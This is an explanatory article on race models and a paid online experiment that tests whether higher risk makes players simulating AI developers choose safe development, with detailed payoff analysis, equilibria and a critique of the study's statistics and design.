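# Behavioural experiments on whether competitive pressure makes AI developers cut safety corners

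## Why run experiments on whether AI developers cut safety corners?

Behavioural experiments on artificial intelligence (AI) races test the common claim that competition pushes AI companies to take fewer precautions than they otherwise would. In these games, each player runs an imaginary company and can develop a technology slowly and safely, or quickly and riskily, while a rival has the same choice. In the main study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paid online participants to play such a game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe or Unsafe. Unsafe brought faster progress and more money per round, but also a higher risk that a winner would lose everything at the end.

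A company that holds back a new AI model for two more months of safety tests gives its competitors two months to win over its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind. It also says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run. Competition is only one possible cause of neglect. Many harms from AI would fall on outsiders, so a developer with no rivals could still spend too little on preventing them. To measure the effect of competition, researchers have to separate these two causes.

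### Dominant choices and dilemmas

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, can make the worry precise. Suppose two laboratories each decide whether to test a new model in full or skip half the tests. If both test in full, each earns 3. If only one skips tests, it reaches the market first and earns 4, while the other earns 1. If both skip tests, neither gains a lead, accidents reduce profits, and each earns 2.

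Skipping is then a dominant choice, meaning that it gives a laboratory a higher payoff whatever its rival does. The laboratory gets 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of 1 against a careless one. Both laboratories skipping is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone, since a laboratory that went back to full testing would drop from 2 to 1. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each player follows a dominant choice and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

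With a small change in the payoffs, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If the laboratory that skips alone earns 2.5 instead of 4, full testing becomes the better reply to a careful rival, while skipping remains the better reply to a careless one. The game then has two equilibria, and which one the laboratories reach depends on what each expects the other to do. People who disagree about AI races often disagree about which of these games describes them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual case for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. That case treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the opponent does. The paper argues that the prize may be smaller than it looks and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race as well.

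In the AI race game, Fernández Domingos and Han set the payments so that Unsafe earns more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival does. A prisoner's dilemma also has a choice that always earns more, but there both players earn less if they both make it. In the race game, two Unsafe players earn more per round than two Safe ones, so the only reason to regret choosing Unsafe is the risk of a setback at the end.

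### What the race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents an early formal model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

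When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The reduction also makes the races that the team would have won anyway more dangerous. With *n* equal teams, it wins one race in *n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*), which is the equilibrium (if μ is at least *en*, teams choose complete safety). Safety falls as the number of teams rises because each team wins less often and so loses less by making its victories more dangerous.

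Armstrong and colleagues solved two further cases, in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. For full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities at all | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then goes only fast enough to stay ahead of the second team, so it is careful when its lead is large and reckless when the race is close. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks and a large field seldom has a weak winner. For example, when capability matters a great deal (μ = 10), going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster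 from 1.3% to 0.5%.

Each team in this model decides once and cannot respond to what a rival does. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) models a race with many rounds, and the AI race game descends from it. Players collect a modest benefit in each round and compete for a large final prize. A safe player pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*, but loses all gains with probability *p*. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy the rival's last move. Players in a simulated population of 100 tend to imitate whoever earns more, without calculating an equilibrium, and the simulation shows which behaviour spreads.

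Suppose the final prize is large and close enough to dwarf the income from single rounds. Two unsafe players split it *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps the winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. Two safe players therefore do better than two unsafe ones when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or equivalently when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But a safe player gets half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. If no setback comes, an unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, sooner in both cases. If the two kinds of opponent are weighted equally, safety spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

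At a speed of 1.5, the speed of Unsafe in the AI race game, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and developers earn more from it, so private and common interests don't conflict. Between 33% and 78%, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, unsafe development spreads even though all developers would earn more by being safe. Above 78%, safety is both more profitable and more common. The later experiment includes risk levels of 60% and 90%, on either side of the upper threshold, so the theory predicts more caution at 90%. The thresholds are only a rough guide to the experiment, though, because its prize is less overwhelming than in the theory and only winners can suffer setbacks.

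Han and colleagues find that with more than two teams, the dilemma zone grows until no region of spontaneous safety remains. When the final prize is far off, the conflict can reverse, with caution spreading where risk-taking would raise average earnings. "Better" throughout means better for the developers in the simulated population. Effects on people outside the race are not counted, so the finding that a low-risk race needs no regulation holds only if accidents harm nobody but the developers.

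*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk that AGI, once achieved, ends in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected payoff from achieving AGI is negative. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well keep racing and hope to win. Extra resources always speed up the race. Below the critical number of firms, they also reduce the risk of catastrophe because each firm can spend part of them on safety, but above that number they increase it.

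### Where the models disagree

Other models of the same race lead to different conclusions. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that each choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it privately first. A strong first-mover advantage can lead both to release too early. But if private tests are unreliable and the two systems share most of their flaws, each firm would rather let the other release first and learn from the result, so both may be more cautious than their joint interest requires.

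It is also unclear how competitors respond when one developer slows down. According to UChicago Harris, if a firm credibly commits to a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, possibly to the benefit of all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a much weaker response. Rivals slow only part of the way, and one laboratory's restraint achieves far less than a rule that binds everyone. Gan also tries to separate the effect of competition from the effect of neglecting harm to others. In the model, three racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The contest for the commercial prize accounts for an average of 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk, though the share depends on which cause is removed first. These figures are illustrative, and a large role for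 competition is partly built into the model, because Gan assumes how hard the laboratories race and then adjusts the strength of the contest until the model reproduces it.

Whether knowing more about capabilities increases the danger also depends on the model's assumptions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the firms are tied, both pause unless their technology is too far ahead of safety knowledge, in which case both race. According to Gan, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in this model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance to be the safest condition.

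### What a paid experiment can add

All these results depend on assumptions about what the players want and how they choose. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams maximise their expected gain, while Han and colleagues assume that players copy those who are more successful. People may do neither. They might match a rival's recklessness out of resentment, or stay careful on principle even when it puts them at a disadvantage, and a mathematical model cannot show how many would. The industry's history is little help, because outsiders rarely learn which tests a company skipped and nobody can rerun the past few years with one fewer laboratory. Han and colleagues said they used models because accessible data was lacking.

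An experiment lets a researcher change one feature of a situation and see how people's choices differ. Each version of the situation is called a treatment. Suppose one group plays a race in which a winner who always chose Unsafe has a 60% chance of losing everything, and a similar group plays the same race with a 90% chance. A difference between the groups' choices shows the effect of the risk, but not the effect of features that both treatments share. Every participant in the AI race game had a rival, so comparing its treatments doesn't show how the same people would have behaved alone.

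Payment gives participants' choices consequences. Anyone can say in a survey that safety comes first, but a player who picks Safe in the game gives up money and falls behind a competitor. The experiment is also framed, meaning that it describes a real-world setting, companies racing for "technological supremacy", rather than an abstract choice between option A and option B. Framing brings the task closer to the question being studied, but it may also suggest to participants that they are supposed to race.

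These games can show how people respond to a given set of incentives, but they can't measure how strongly real companies are tempted to cut corners, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. If the game rewards Unsafe more than the industry rewards cutting corners, participants will look more reckless than developers are. Finding out whether companies with boards, regulators and reputations have similar incentives, and respond to them in the same way, requires other evidence.

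Experiments also produce many patterns that researchers weren't looking for, and some arise by chance. A researcher who makes twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one to appear statistically significant even if there are no real effects. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publicly fix their hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. Fernández Domingos and Han registered theirs on 24 May 2024, including the hypothesis that players would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. A test chosen after seeing the data is exploratory. It can reveal something true and important, but researchers need a new experiment to confirm the result.

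The experiment grew out of *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, a project that Teesside University, where Han works, began on 31 May 2023. It was funded by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called two months earlier for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute also funded Han's theoretical work through *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023), a separate grant of $224,747 for computational models of AI races. The project planned to pay people to play out an AI competition and to test remedies such as penalties for unsafe behaviour, rewards for safe behaviour and safety agreements. The applicants wrote that earlier research on regulating AI safety had been mainly theoretical, and that while experiments of this type had proved useful on climate change and social dilemmas, the approach "has never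 been studied for AI risks".

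## How does the AI race experiment work, and what does it reward?

Fernández Domingos and Han ran the AI race game online as the second of two tasks in a session of about 20 minutes. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and paid them £2 plus a bonus that depended on their choices. The first task measured willingness to take risks. Each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 experimental currency units (ECU) to an even chance of 2 or 70 ECU, with 100 ECU worth £2. Participants did not learn the result of their gamble until the end of the session, so nobody started the race knowing whether they had won or lost.

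### One game as a participant saw it

The computer then matched each participant with another, whom the instructions called the competitor. The player whose company had taken more development steps by the end would achieve technological supremacy. The instructions labelled the two options SAFE and UNSAFE but never said the technology was AI. Participants had five attempts to pass a comprehension test before the race could start.

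In every round, the two players chose at the same time, with a limit of two minutes. The next screen showed what both had chosen, what each had earned and how many steps each had advanced. Players could also follow their earnings, progress and risk so far. From round 5 onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds the average (the instructions said ten, by mistake). These were the payments and steps for a single round:

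| Player's choice | ECU if the rival chooses Safe | ECU if the rival chooses Unsafe | Steps forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 |

The player with more steps at the end won a prize of 100 ECU. If the players finished level, each received 50.

Most of the money was in the prize. Choosing Unsafe added 1.4 ECU (less than 3 pence) to a player's income from the round, whatever the rival did. Over nine rounds that came to about 25 pence, while the prize was worth £2, as much as the fee for the whole session. A player who thought mainly about money would therefore have chosen Unsafe more to win the prize than for the extra income.

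The round payments come from the theoretical model by Han and colleagues. In each round, the two companies split a market worth 4 ECU in proportion to their speed, and a Safe company pays 1 ECU for its precautions. Two Safe companies therefore keep 1 ECU each, while two Unsafe companies keep 2 each. If a Safe company with speed 1 meets an Unsafe one with speed 1.5, the Unsafe company gets 2.4 ECU and the Safe company gets 1.6, which leaves it 0.6 after paying for precautions. A player whose rival switches from Safe to Unsafe loses only 0.4 ECU of income in that round, but can also lose the prize because the rival moves half a step further.

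The experiment differs from the model in two ways that affect which choices are rewarded. In the model, the race ends when a company completes a fixed number of steps, so two unsafe companies reach the prize sooner than two safe ones. In the experiment, the race ends after a random number of rounds, however fast the players move. Two players who always choose Unsafe therefore tie, just as two Safe players do, and gain nothing from their speed. The model also includes a chance that someone discovers a company's unsafe development, in which case the company earns nothing in that round. Fernández Domingos and Han left this out of the experiment.

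### How a setback works

A setback wipes out everything a player has earned in the race, including the prize. Its probability depends on how often the player chose Unsafe:

probability of a setback = risk ceiling × (number of Unsafe choices ÷ number of rounds)

The risk ceiling is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment, and the instructions are otherwise identical. With a ceiling of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds has a 20% chance of a setback. If the winner suffers a setback, the rival loses nothing but doesn't receive the prize either. Players who tie each face their own risk, with half the prize at stake.

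According to the instructions, a winner who had a setback would lose all their earnings. A participant might have thought this included the money from the gamble, but only earnings from the race were at risk.

The formula uses the share of Unsafe choices rather than their number, so later Safe choices reduce the risk from earlier Unsafe ones. If a player in the 60% treatment chooses Unsafe in round 1 and Safe in every later round, the risk falls from 60% after round 1 to 30% after round 2, 12% after round 5 and under 7% after round 9. The game therefore doesn't represent a flaw that a company builds into its technology early and can't remove later.

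Players who finish behind face no risk. They win no prize, but they keep their income from every round, even if they chose Unsafe each time. This rule has precedents. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, because a team whose careless AI causes one before any other team finishes has, by definition, won the race. Han and colleagues' payoff table likewise assigns no risk to a player who copies an always unsafe rival and finishes behind, although that player is unsafe in every round but the first.

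The rule is easier to justify in Armstrong and colleagues' model than in the experiment. In their model, a losing team never completes its AI, so it has no AI that could go wrong. In the experiment, a losing company has earned money from its technology in every round, and it isn't clear why its unsafe products should be harmless just because a competitor is half a step ahead.

### Four strategies in a nine-round race

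To work out what the rules reward, Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies:

- Always Safe chooses Safe in every round.
- Always Unsafe chooses Unsafe in every round.
- Conditionally Safe opens with Safe and then copies the rival's previous choice.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival's previous choice.

The two copying strategies are versions of tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy from research on repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Fernández Domingos and Han chose this set of strategies after analysing what participants did, so the comparison helps interpret the results, but the experiment did not test it as a prediction.

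Suppose that a race lasts exactly nine rounds, Always Unsafe meets Always Safe, and the risk ceiling is 60%. The Unsafe player earns 2.4 ECU nine times, or 21.6, and wins the prize, for a total of 121.6. The chance of keeping it is 40%, so the expected earnings are 48.6. The Safe player earns 0.6 nine times, which makes 5.4. The same arithmetic gives the expected earnings for other pairs:

| First player against second player | 10% ceiling | 60% ceiling | 90% ceiling |
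|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe against Always Safe | 59 and 59 | 59 and 59 | 59 and 59 |
| Always Unsafe against Always Unsafe | 61.2 and 61.2 | 27.2 and 27.2 | 6.8 and 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe against Always Safe | 109.4 and 5.4 | 48.6 and 5.4 | 12.2 and 5.4 |
| Conditionally Antisocial Safe against Always Safe | 109.2 and 8.6 | 103.0 and 8.6 | 99.4 and 8.6 |
| Always Unsafe against Conditionally Safe | 106.6 and 16.6 | 47.4 and 16.6 | 11.8 and 16.6 |
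| Conditionally Antisocial Safe against Conditionally Safe | 108.0 and 12.6 | 76.3 and 12.6 | 57.2 and 12.6 |

Two players who both use Conditionally Safe never see an Unsafe choice to copy, so they earn 59 each, the same as two Always Safe players. Two players who both open with Unsafe and then copy each other choose Unsafe throughout, so they earn the same as two Always Unsafe players.

In the last pair, each player copies the other's previous choice, so they take turns choosing Unsafe. The player who opened with Unsafe is half a step ahead after every odd round and level after every even one. The table shows nine rounds, so that player wins. In a ten-round race, the two would tie and earn 35.8 each at the 90% ceiling.

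### The thresholds between safe and unsafe play

The analysis starts with a simpler game in which the only strategies are Always Safe and Always Unsafe. Their average earnings over races of random length are the same as in a nine-round race, so the table's first three rows are enough to find where the incentives change. Here *r* is the risk ceiling.

Two players who always choose Safe earn 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each. Two who always choose Unsafe would earn 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 each without setbacks, and each keeps that amount with probability 1 − *r*. Average earnings are equal when 68 × (1 − *r*) = 59, so *r* is about 13%. Above that risk, both players do better on average if they are always Safe than if they are always Unsafe. In the lowest-risk treatment, where *r* is 10%, two Unsafe players earn slightly more on average, so private and common interests do not conflict.

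Safe becomes the best reply to a Safe rival only at a much higher ceiling. A player who switches from Always Safe to Always Unsafe wins the whole prize and earns 121.6 × (1 − *r*) instead of 59, so switching earns more until *r* reaches 52%.

Against an Always Unsafe rival, a player earns 68 × (1 − *r*) by always choosing Unsafe and 5.4 by always choosing Safe. Unsafe is the better reply until *r* reaches 92%, so even at the highest ceiling in the experiment, a player choosing between these two strategies earns slightly more with Unsafe.

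At ceilings between 52% and 92%, the simpler game has two equilibria: both players are always Safe, or both are always Unsafe. The 60% and 90% treatments both fall in this range. At 60%, Always Safe pays better only if a player believes the rival is at least 68% likely to be always Safe, while at 90% a likelihood of 3% is enough. If a player thinks the rival is equally likely to be always Safe or always Unsafe, Always Safe pays better at ceilings above 66%.

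The experiment's thresholds of 13% and 66% correspond to 33% and 78% in Han and colleagues' theory for a race with an overwhelming prize. The experiment's first threshold is lower because two Unsafe players don't reach the prize sooner than two Safe players, as they do in the theory. The three treatments still fall in the theory's three zones, with the 60% treatment in the dilemma zone.

### Why Always Safe is never an equilibrium

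The copying strategies, however, let a player beat a Safe rival with little risk. Against an Always Safe player, Conditionally Antisocial Safe chooses Unsafe once, gains half a step, and then copies the rival's Safe choices for the rest of the race, so it always wins. In a nine-round race, one choice in nine is Unsafe, so the chance of a setback is about 1% at the lowest ceiling, 7% at the middle one and 10% at the highest. Even at the 90% ceiling, the winner can expect to earn 99.4, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

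Once the copying strategies are available, two Always Safe players are therefore not in equilibrium in any treatment. A rival who gets half a step ahead can stay ahead without giving up anything more, because an Always Safe player never tries to catch up.

Conditionally Safe does respond, and whether this is enough to deter an Unsafe opening depends on the risk ceiling. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated average earnings over races of random length and found these equilibria among the four strategies:

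| Risk ceiling | What both players do in equilibrium | Each player's expected earnings | Earnings if both always chose Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe or Conditionally Antisocial Safe | 61.2 | 59 |
| 60% | Always Unsafe or Conditionally Antisocial Safe | 27.2 | 59 |
| 90% | Conditionally Safe | 59 | 59 |

At 10% and 60%, both players choose Unsafe in every round, whichever of the two strategies each one uses. At 60%, each earns less than half of what they could have earned.

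The equilibrium at the 90% ceiling holds because a player using Conditionally Safe responds to an opening Unsafe choice by choosing Unsafe in the next round. The players then alternate, so each is Unsafe about half the time. The player who opened with Unsafe wins only if the race ends after an odd number of rounds, and then has about a 50% chance of losing everything. Averaged over all possible race lengths, opening with Unsafe against Conditionally Safe earns 46.6, well below the 59 a player gets by staying Safe.

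At 60%, the same opening earns 61.6, which beats 59 by about 5 pence. The equilibrium at 60% is less secure than it looks in the table. Against a rival who opens with Unsafe and then copies, a player earns 27.2 by doing the same and 26.6 with Conditionally Safe, a difference of about a penny. At a ceiling slightly above 65%, an Unsafe opening would no longer beat Conditionally Safe. A participant's mild dislike of the word "unsafe" might easily outweigh these margins, so the theory's prediction is much less robust for the 60% treatment than for the 10% one.

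In a simulated population, however, small differences in earnings can lead to large differences in behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han ran such a simulation with the same kind of imitation as Han and colleagues, plus occasional random switches of strategy. When imitation is reliable, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe at the 10% ceiling, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which repeats the game with AI models, gives the predicted share of Unsafe choices at these ceilings as 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9%. The drop between 60% and 90% is so steep only because almost the whole population settles on one strategy. With more random switching, the population is spread more evenly over all four strategies.

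The equilibria also depend on limiting players to these four strategies, whereas real participants could choose freely in every round. For example, a player in the 90% treatment who faces Conditionally Safe could play Safe for four rounds, Unsafe in round 5, and Safe again from then on. If the race ends after round 5, that player wins the full prize. If it continues, the rival copies the Unsafe choice in round 6 and the two are level again. This plan earns an average of 61.3, slightly more than the 59 from always playing Safe. Mutual Conditionally Safe play is therefore not an equilibrium of the full game.

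### What Unsafe is worth to a player ahead or behind

Only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so the risk of choosing Unsafe depends on a player's position. For a player who is certain to lose, Unsafe adds 1.4 ECU per round and carries no risk, whatever the ceiling.

For someone who is certain to win a nine-round race, each Unsafe choice raises the chance of a setback by a ninth of the ceiling. With about 110 ECU at stake, this costs an average of 1.2 ECU at the 10% ceiling, 7 at 60% and 11 at 90%. The extra income from each Unsafe choice is still only 1.4 ECU, so Unsafe roughly breaks even at the 10% ceiling and loses money at the other two.

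When the outcome is still open, the prize outweighs both of these amounts. For example, two players might each have chosen Safe eight times when they reach the ninth round, which turns out to be the last. If only one of them chooses Unsafe in that round, that player gets the whole prize instead of half. Allowing for the risk of a setback, the gain is worth 50 ECU at the 10% ceiling, 44 at 60% and 40 at 90%.

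Pham and colleagues write that exposing only the player in front to a setback makes Unsafe a genuine gamble rather than a free speed advantage. This is true for a player who has a chance of winning, but a player with no chance risks nothing by choosing Unsafe. A player who has fallen behind and switches to Unsafe may be desperate to catch up, or may simply have noticed that the risk is gone. The rules reward the switch in either case, so the choice alone doesn't show the player's motive.

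A player can rarely be certain of losing before the race ends. Choosing Unsafe gains half a step per round on a rival who chooses Safe, so a player who is one step behind can draw level in two rounds if the rival keeps choosing Safe. But a player who chooses Safe even once against a rival who always chooses Unsafe stays behind for the rest of the race, because the player can at most match that rival's speed.

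### When losing pays better than tying

At the 90% risk ceiling, a player earns more on average by finishing behind an Always Unsafe rival than by tying. If the player also chooses Unsafe in all nine rounds, they tie and earn 68 ECU, but a 90% chance of losing it reduces the expected result to 6.8 ECU. If the player chooses Safe once and Unsafe eight times, the rival wins by half a step. The player gives up half the prize and 1.4 ECU of income but keeps the remaining 16.6 ECU for certain.

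The player could make the single Safe choice in any round. A player using Conditionally Safe makes it in round 1, before seeing what the rival does, and copies the rival's Unsafe choices from then on. This is why Conditionally Safe earns 16.6 against a reckless rival, while Always Safe earns 5.4. A player earns more by deliberately finishing behind only when the ceiling is above about 76%. In the 60% treatment, a tie is still worth 27.2, so the player does better by matching the rival.

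No other plan does better against an Always Unsafe rival at the 90% ceiling than this plan of eight Unsafe choices and one Safe choice, because each additional Safe choice costs another 1.4 ECU without reducing the risk. In the 60% treatment, the best reply to the same rival is nine Unsafe choices. Raising the ceiling from 60% to 90% therefore gives players who expect a reckless opponent a reason to change only one choice in nine, even though it changes whether they should try to win. The share of Unsafe choices, the experiment's main measure of behaviour, would barely change.

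## Does raising the risk make players choose safer development?

Players in the AI race game chose Unsafe about as often when the risk ceiling was 90% as when it was 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher ceiling would make them more careful. From the second round onwards, the average share of Unsafe choices was 55.8% at the 60% ceiling and 56.4% at the 90% ceiling. It was 64.0% in a treatment the researchers added later, with a 10% ceiling. This suggests that players responded to risk, although some of the gap could be because the three treatments ran at different times with different groups of people.

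### Who took part

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished the experiment. Another 121 never started the race: 87 ran out of time in earlier parts of the session, such as the comprehension test; 27 failed that test five times; four left before the gamble task; and three waited 15 minutes without getting a competitor. The remaining ten were in five races that stopped early because one player took more than two minutes over a decision.

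The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. It starts at round 2 because it relates each choice to what happened in the previous round. It excludes people with no valid nationality record and includes one person who dropped out after four rounds. The published counts are slightly inconsistent, since two missing records are supposed to explain the loss of three participants from the 90% treatment. A difference of one person is too small to affect the results. Women and men took part in equal numbers, and the average age was 28.5. Participants had about 46 nationalities, though 44% were South African and 11% Polish.

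The fixed fee of £2 for 20 minutes works out at £6 an hour, the lowest rate Prolific allows. Haycraft Mee (2022) announced this minimum when Prolific raised it from £5. Prolific recommends at least £9 an hour in *Promoting Participant wellbeing and engagement*. Because the fee was so low, a participant who picked the guaranteed gamble and then tied in a nine-round race without any Unsafe choices earned nearly half of their total pay from the bonus of £1.74.

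### The preregistered predictions

The preregistration covered only the treatments with ceilings of 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90%. They also predicted that people's general willingness to take risks, measured by the gamble task, would influence how often they chose Unsafe in both treatments, and more strongly at 90%. Whether the ceiling changes the mix of strategies people use was an exploratory question from the start.

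The data supported none of these predictions. The following table shows the results for all three treatments, along with some differences between the groups:

| | 10% ceiling | 60% ceiling | 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | November 2024 to July 2025 | June to July 2024 | August to October 2024 |
| Recruited | 147 | 128 | 196 |
| Finished | 97 | 104 | 139 |
| In the main analysis | 97 | 105 | 136 |
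| South Africans in the analysis | 67 (69%) | 24 (23%) | 58 (43%) |
| Average gamble (0 = safest, 5 = riskiest) | 1.85 | 2.22 | 2.37 |
| Average share of Unsafe choices from round 2 | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

Players chose Unsafe slightly more often with a 90% ceiling than with a 60% ceiling. Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference in averages by the typical spread among individuals, is −0.027 for this comparison. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. If the ceiling had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance 84% of the time. Including the first round doesn't change the result.

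The preregistered regression gave no sign of an effect either (*p* = 0.69). It allows each pair of players to have its own general level of Unsafe play. It also controls for the players' previous choices and their positions in the race. The ceiling may have influenced both, so the regression, unlike the simple comparison of averages, could miss part of the ceiling's effect.

Because players didn't adjust their choices, the higher maximum risk made their races more dangerous. A winner who chose Unsafe in 56% of rounds had about a 34% chance of a setback in the 60% treatment and about 50% in the 90% treatment.

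### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the effect is zero. If every participant had acted independently, the published figures would imply a 95% confidence interval from about 5 percentage points less Unsafe play at the 90% ceiling to about 7 points more. But participants played in pairs and responded to each other, so two players in the same race provide less information than two players in separate races. In the extreme case, where both players in every pair made the same share of Unsafe choices, the interval would widen to from about 8 points less to about 9 points more.

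The interval rules out the theory's prediction that Unsafe play would fall from nearly universal at the 60% ceiling to almost none at 90%. Players who expected a reckless rival had reason to change only one choice in nine, but the interval also rules out the 11-percentage-point drop this would produce.

The study could easily have missed a drop of 5 points, however. With this many participants, the true difference would have to be about 8 or 9 points for the study to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, or more if players in a pair behave alike. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they didn't design the study to detect an effect as small as the one they observed.

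Each participant also saw only one ceiling. People told that the risk could reach 60% may think of it as high, just as people told 90% would. If the same people had played under both ceilings, the contrast might have made them more careful at 90%. So the result doesn't show that people would ignore an increase in risk that they could see happening.

In their discussion, Fernández Domingos and Han write that participants did reduce Unsafe behaviour when the risk ceiling was high, citing the most common share of Unsafe choices, which was lower at the 90% ceiling. But the average share was no lower than at 60%, so other participants must have chosen Unsafe more often. The winner's and loser's shares of Unsafe choices were also more strongly correlated at higher ceilings. A higher ceiling might therefore lead both players to be more cautious in some pairs and more reckless in others. This idea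 comes from exploring the data and would need a new experiment to test it.

Their other evidence for a reduction is the simulation, which they say reproduces the treatments' effect. This evidence is weak because they chose the simulated strategies after analysing the participants' choices, then adjusted how strongly the simulated players favour successful strategies until the model fitted the data.

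### The added treatment with a 10% ceiling

After the first wave of data collection, Fernández Domingos and Han noticed that many participants had started with Unsafe and then responded to what their rival did. They added this behaviour to their theoretical model, which then predicted clearer differences at lower risk. They then added the treatment with the 10% ceiling. Comparing this treatment with the others is exploratory because the comparison wasn't part of the preregistered test. The comparison is still better evidence than a pattern found by searching through finished data, because they updated the model before collecting the new data.

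Unsafe play was 8.2 points higher at the 10% ceiling than at 60%, and 7.6 points higher than at 90%. Both effects are small to moderate (*d* = 0.34 and 0.32) and just significant at the 5% level after correction for three comparisons (*p* = 0.049 for each). Including the first round lowers the *p*-values to 0.027 and 0.016.

All four of these tests treat the two players in a pair as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran regressions that account for similarity within pairs and adjust for sex, age, nationality and gamble choice. In the simplest one, Unsafe play is about 4 points lower at the 60% ceiling than at 10%, and about 6 points lower at 90% than at 10%. The margins of error are roughly 10 and 9 points, so neither difference is statistically significant. The estimates are smaller than the raw differences partly because of the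 adjustments and because these regressions weight every decision equally, so people in long races count for more.

The paper's summary statistics and regressions show that Unsafe play was lower at the 60% and 90% ceilings than at 10%. But in the caption to their graph of average Unsafe choices, Fernández Domingos and Han write that it was significantly higher. In November 2026, the economics index IDEAS listed no revised or journal version of the paper.

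### Different people at different times

The treatments ran one after another. The 60% treatment ran from 25 June to 15 July 2024, the 90% treatment from 15 August to 31 October 2024, and the 10% treatment from 11 November 2024 to 30 July 2025. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the three ceilings during the same period, which would have made the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. Differences in behaviour may therefore come from the ceiling or from who signed up at the time.

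South Africans made up 69% of the analysed participants at the 10% ceiling but only 23% at the 60% ceiling. This difference could have affected the results, because willingness to take risks varies between countries, and so do prices. A £2 prize buys more in South Africa than in Britain, so the treatment with the lowest risk may have had the highest stakes in practice.

In the regressions, South Africans chose Unsafe about 4 points more often than people of other nationalities (excluding Poles, who have their own category), though the difference isn't statistically significant. If the true difference is 4 points, the different shares of South Africans in the 10% and 60% treatments explain less than 2 points of the 8-point gap between them. At the upper end of the margin of error, they would explain about 5. Nationality alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could explain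 a good part of it.

Every treatment included some South Africans, so a regression can adjust for nationality by comparing them across treatments. But it can't separate the effect of the ceiling from the effect of timing, because no two treatments ran on the same dates. Participants recruited in July 2025 may have differed from those recruited a year earlier, for example in their experience with online experiments or in what they had heard about races between technology companies.

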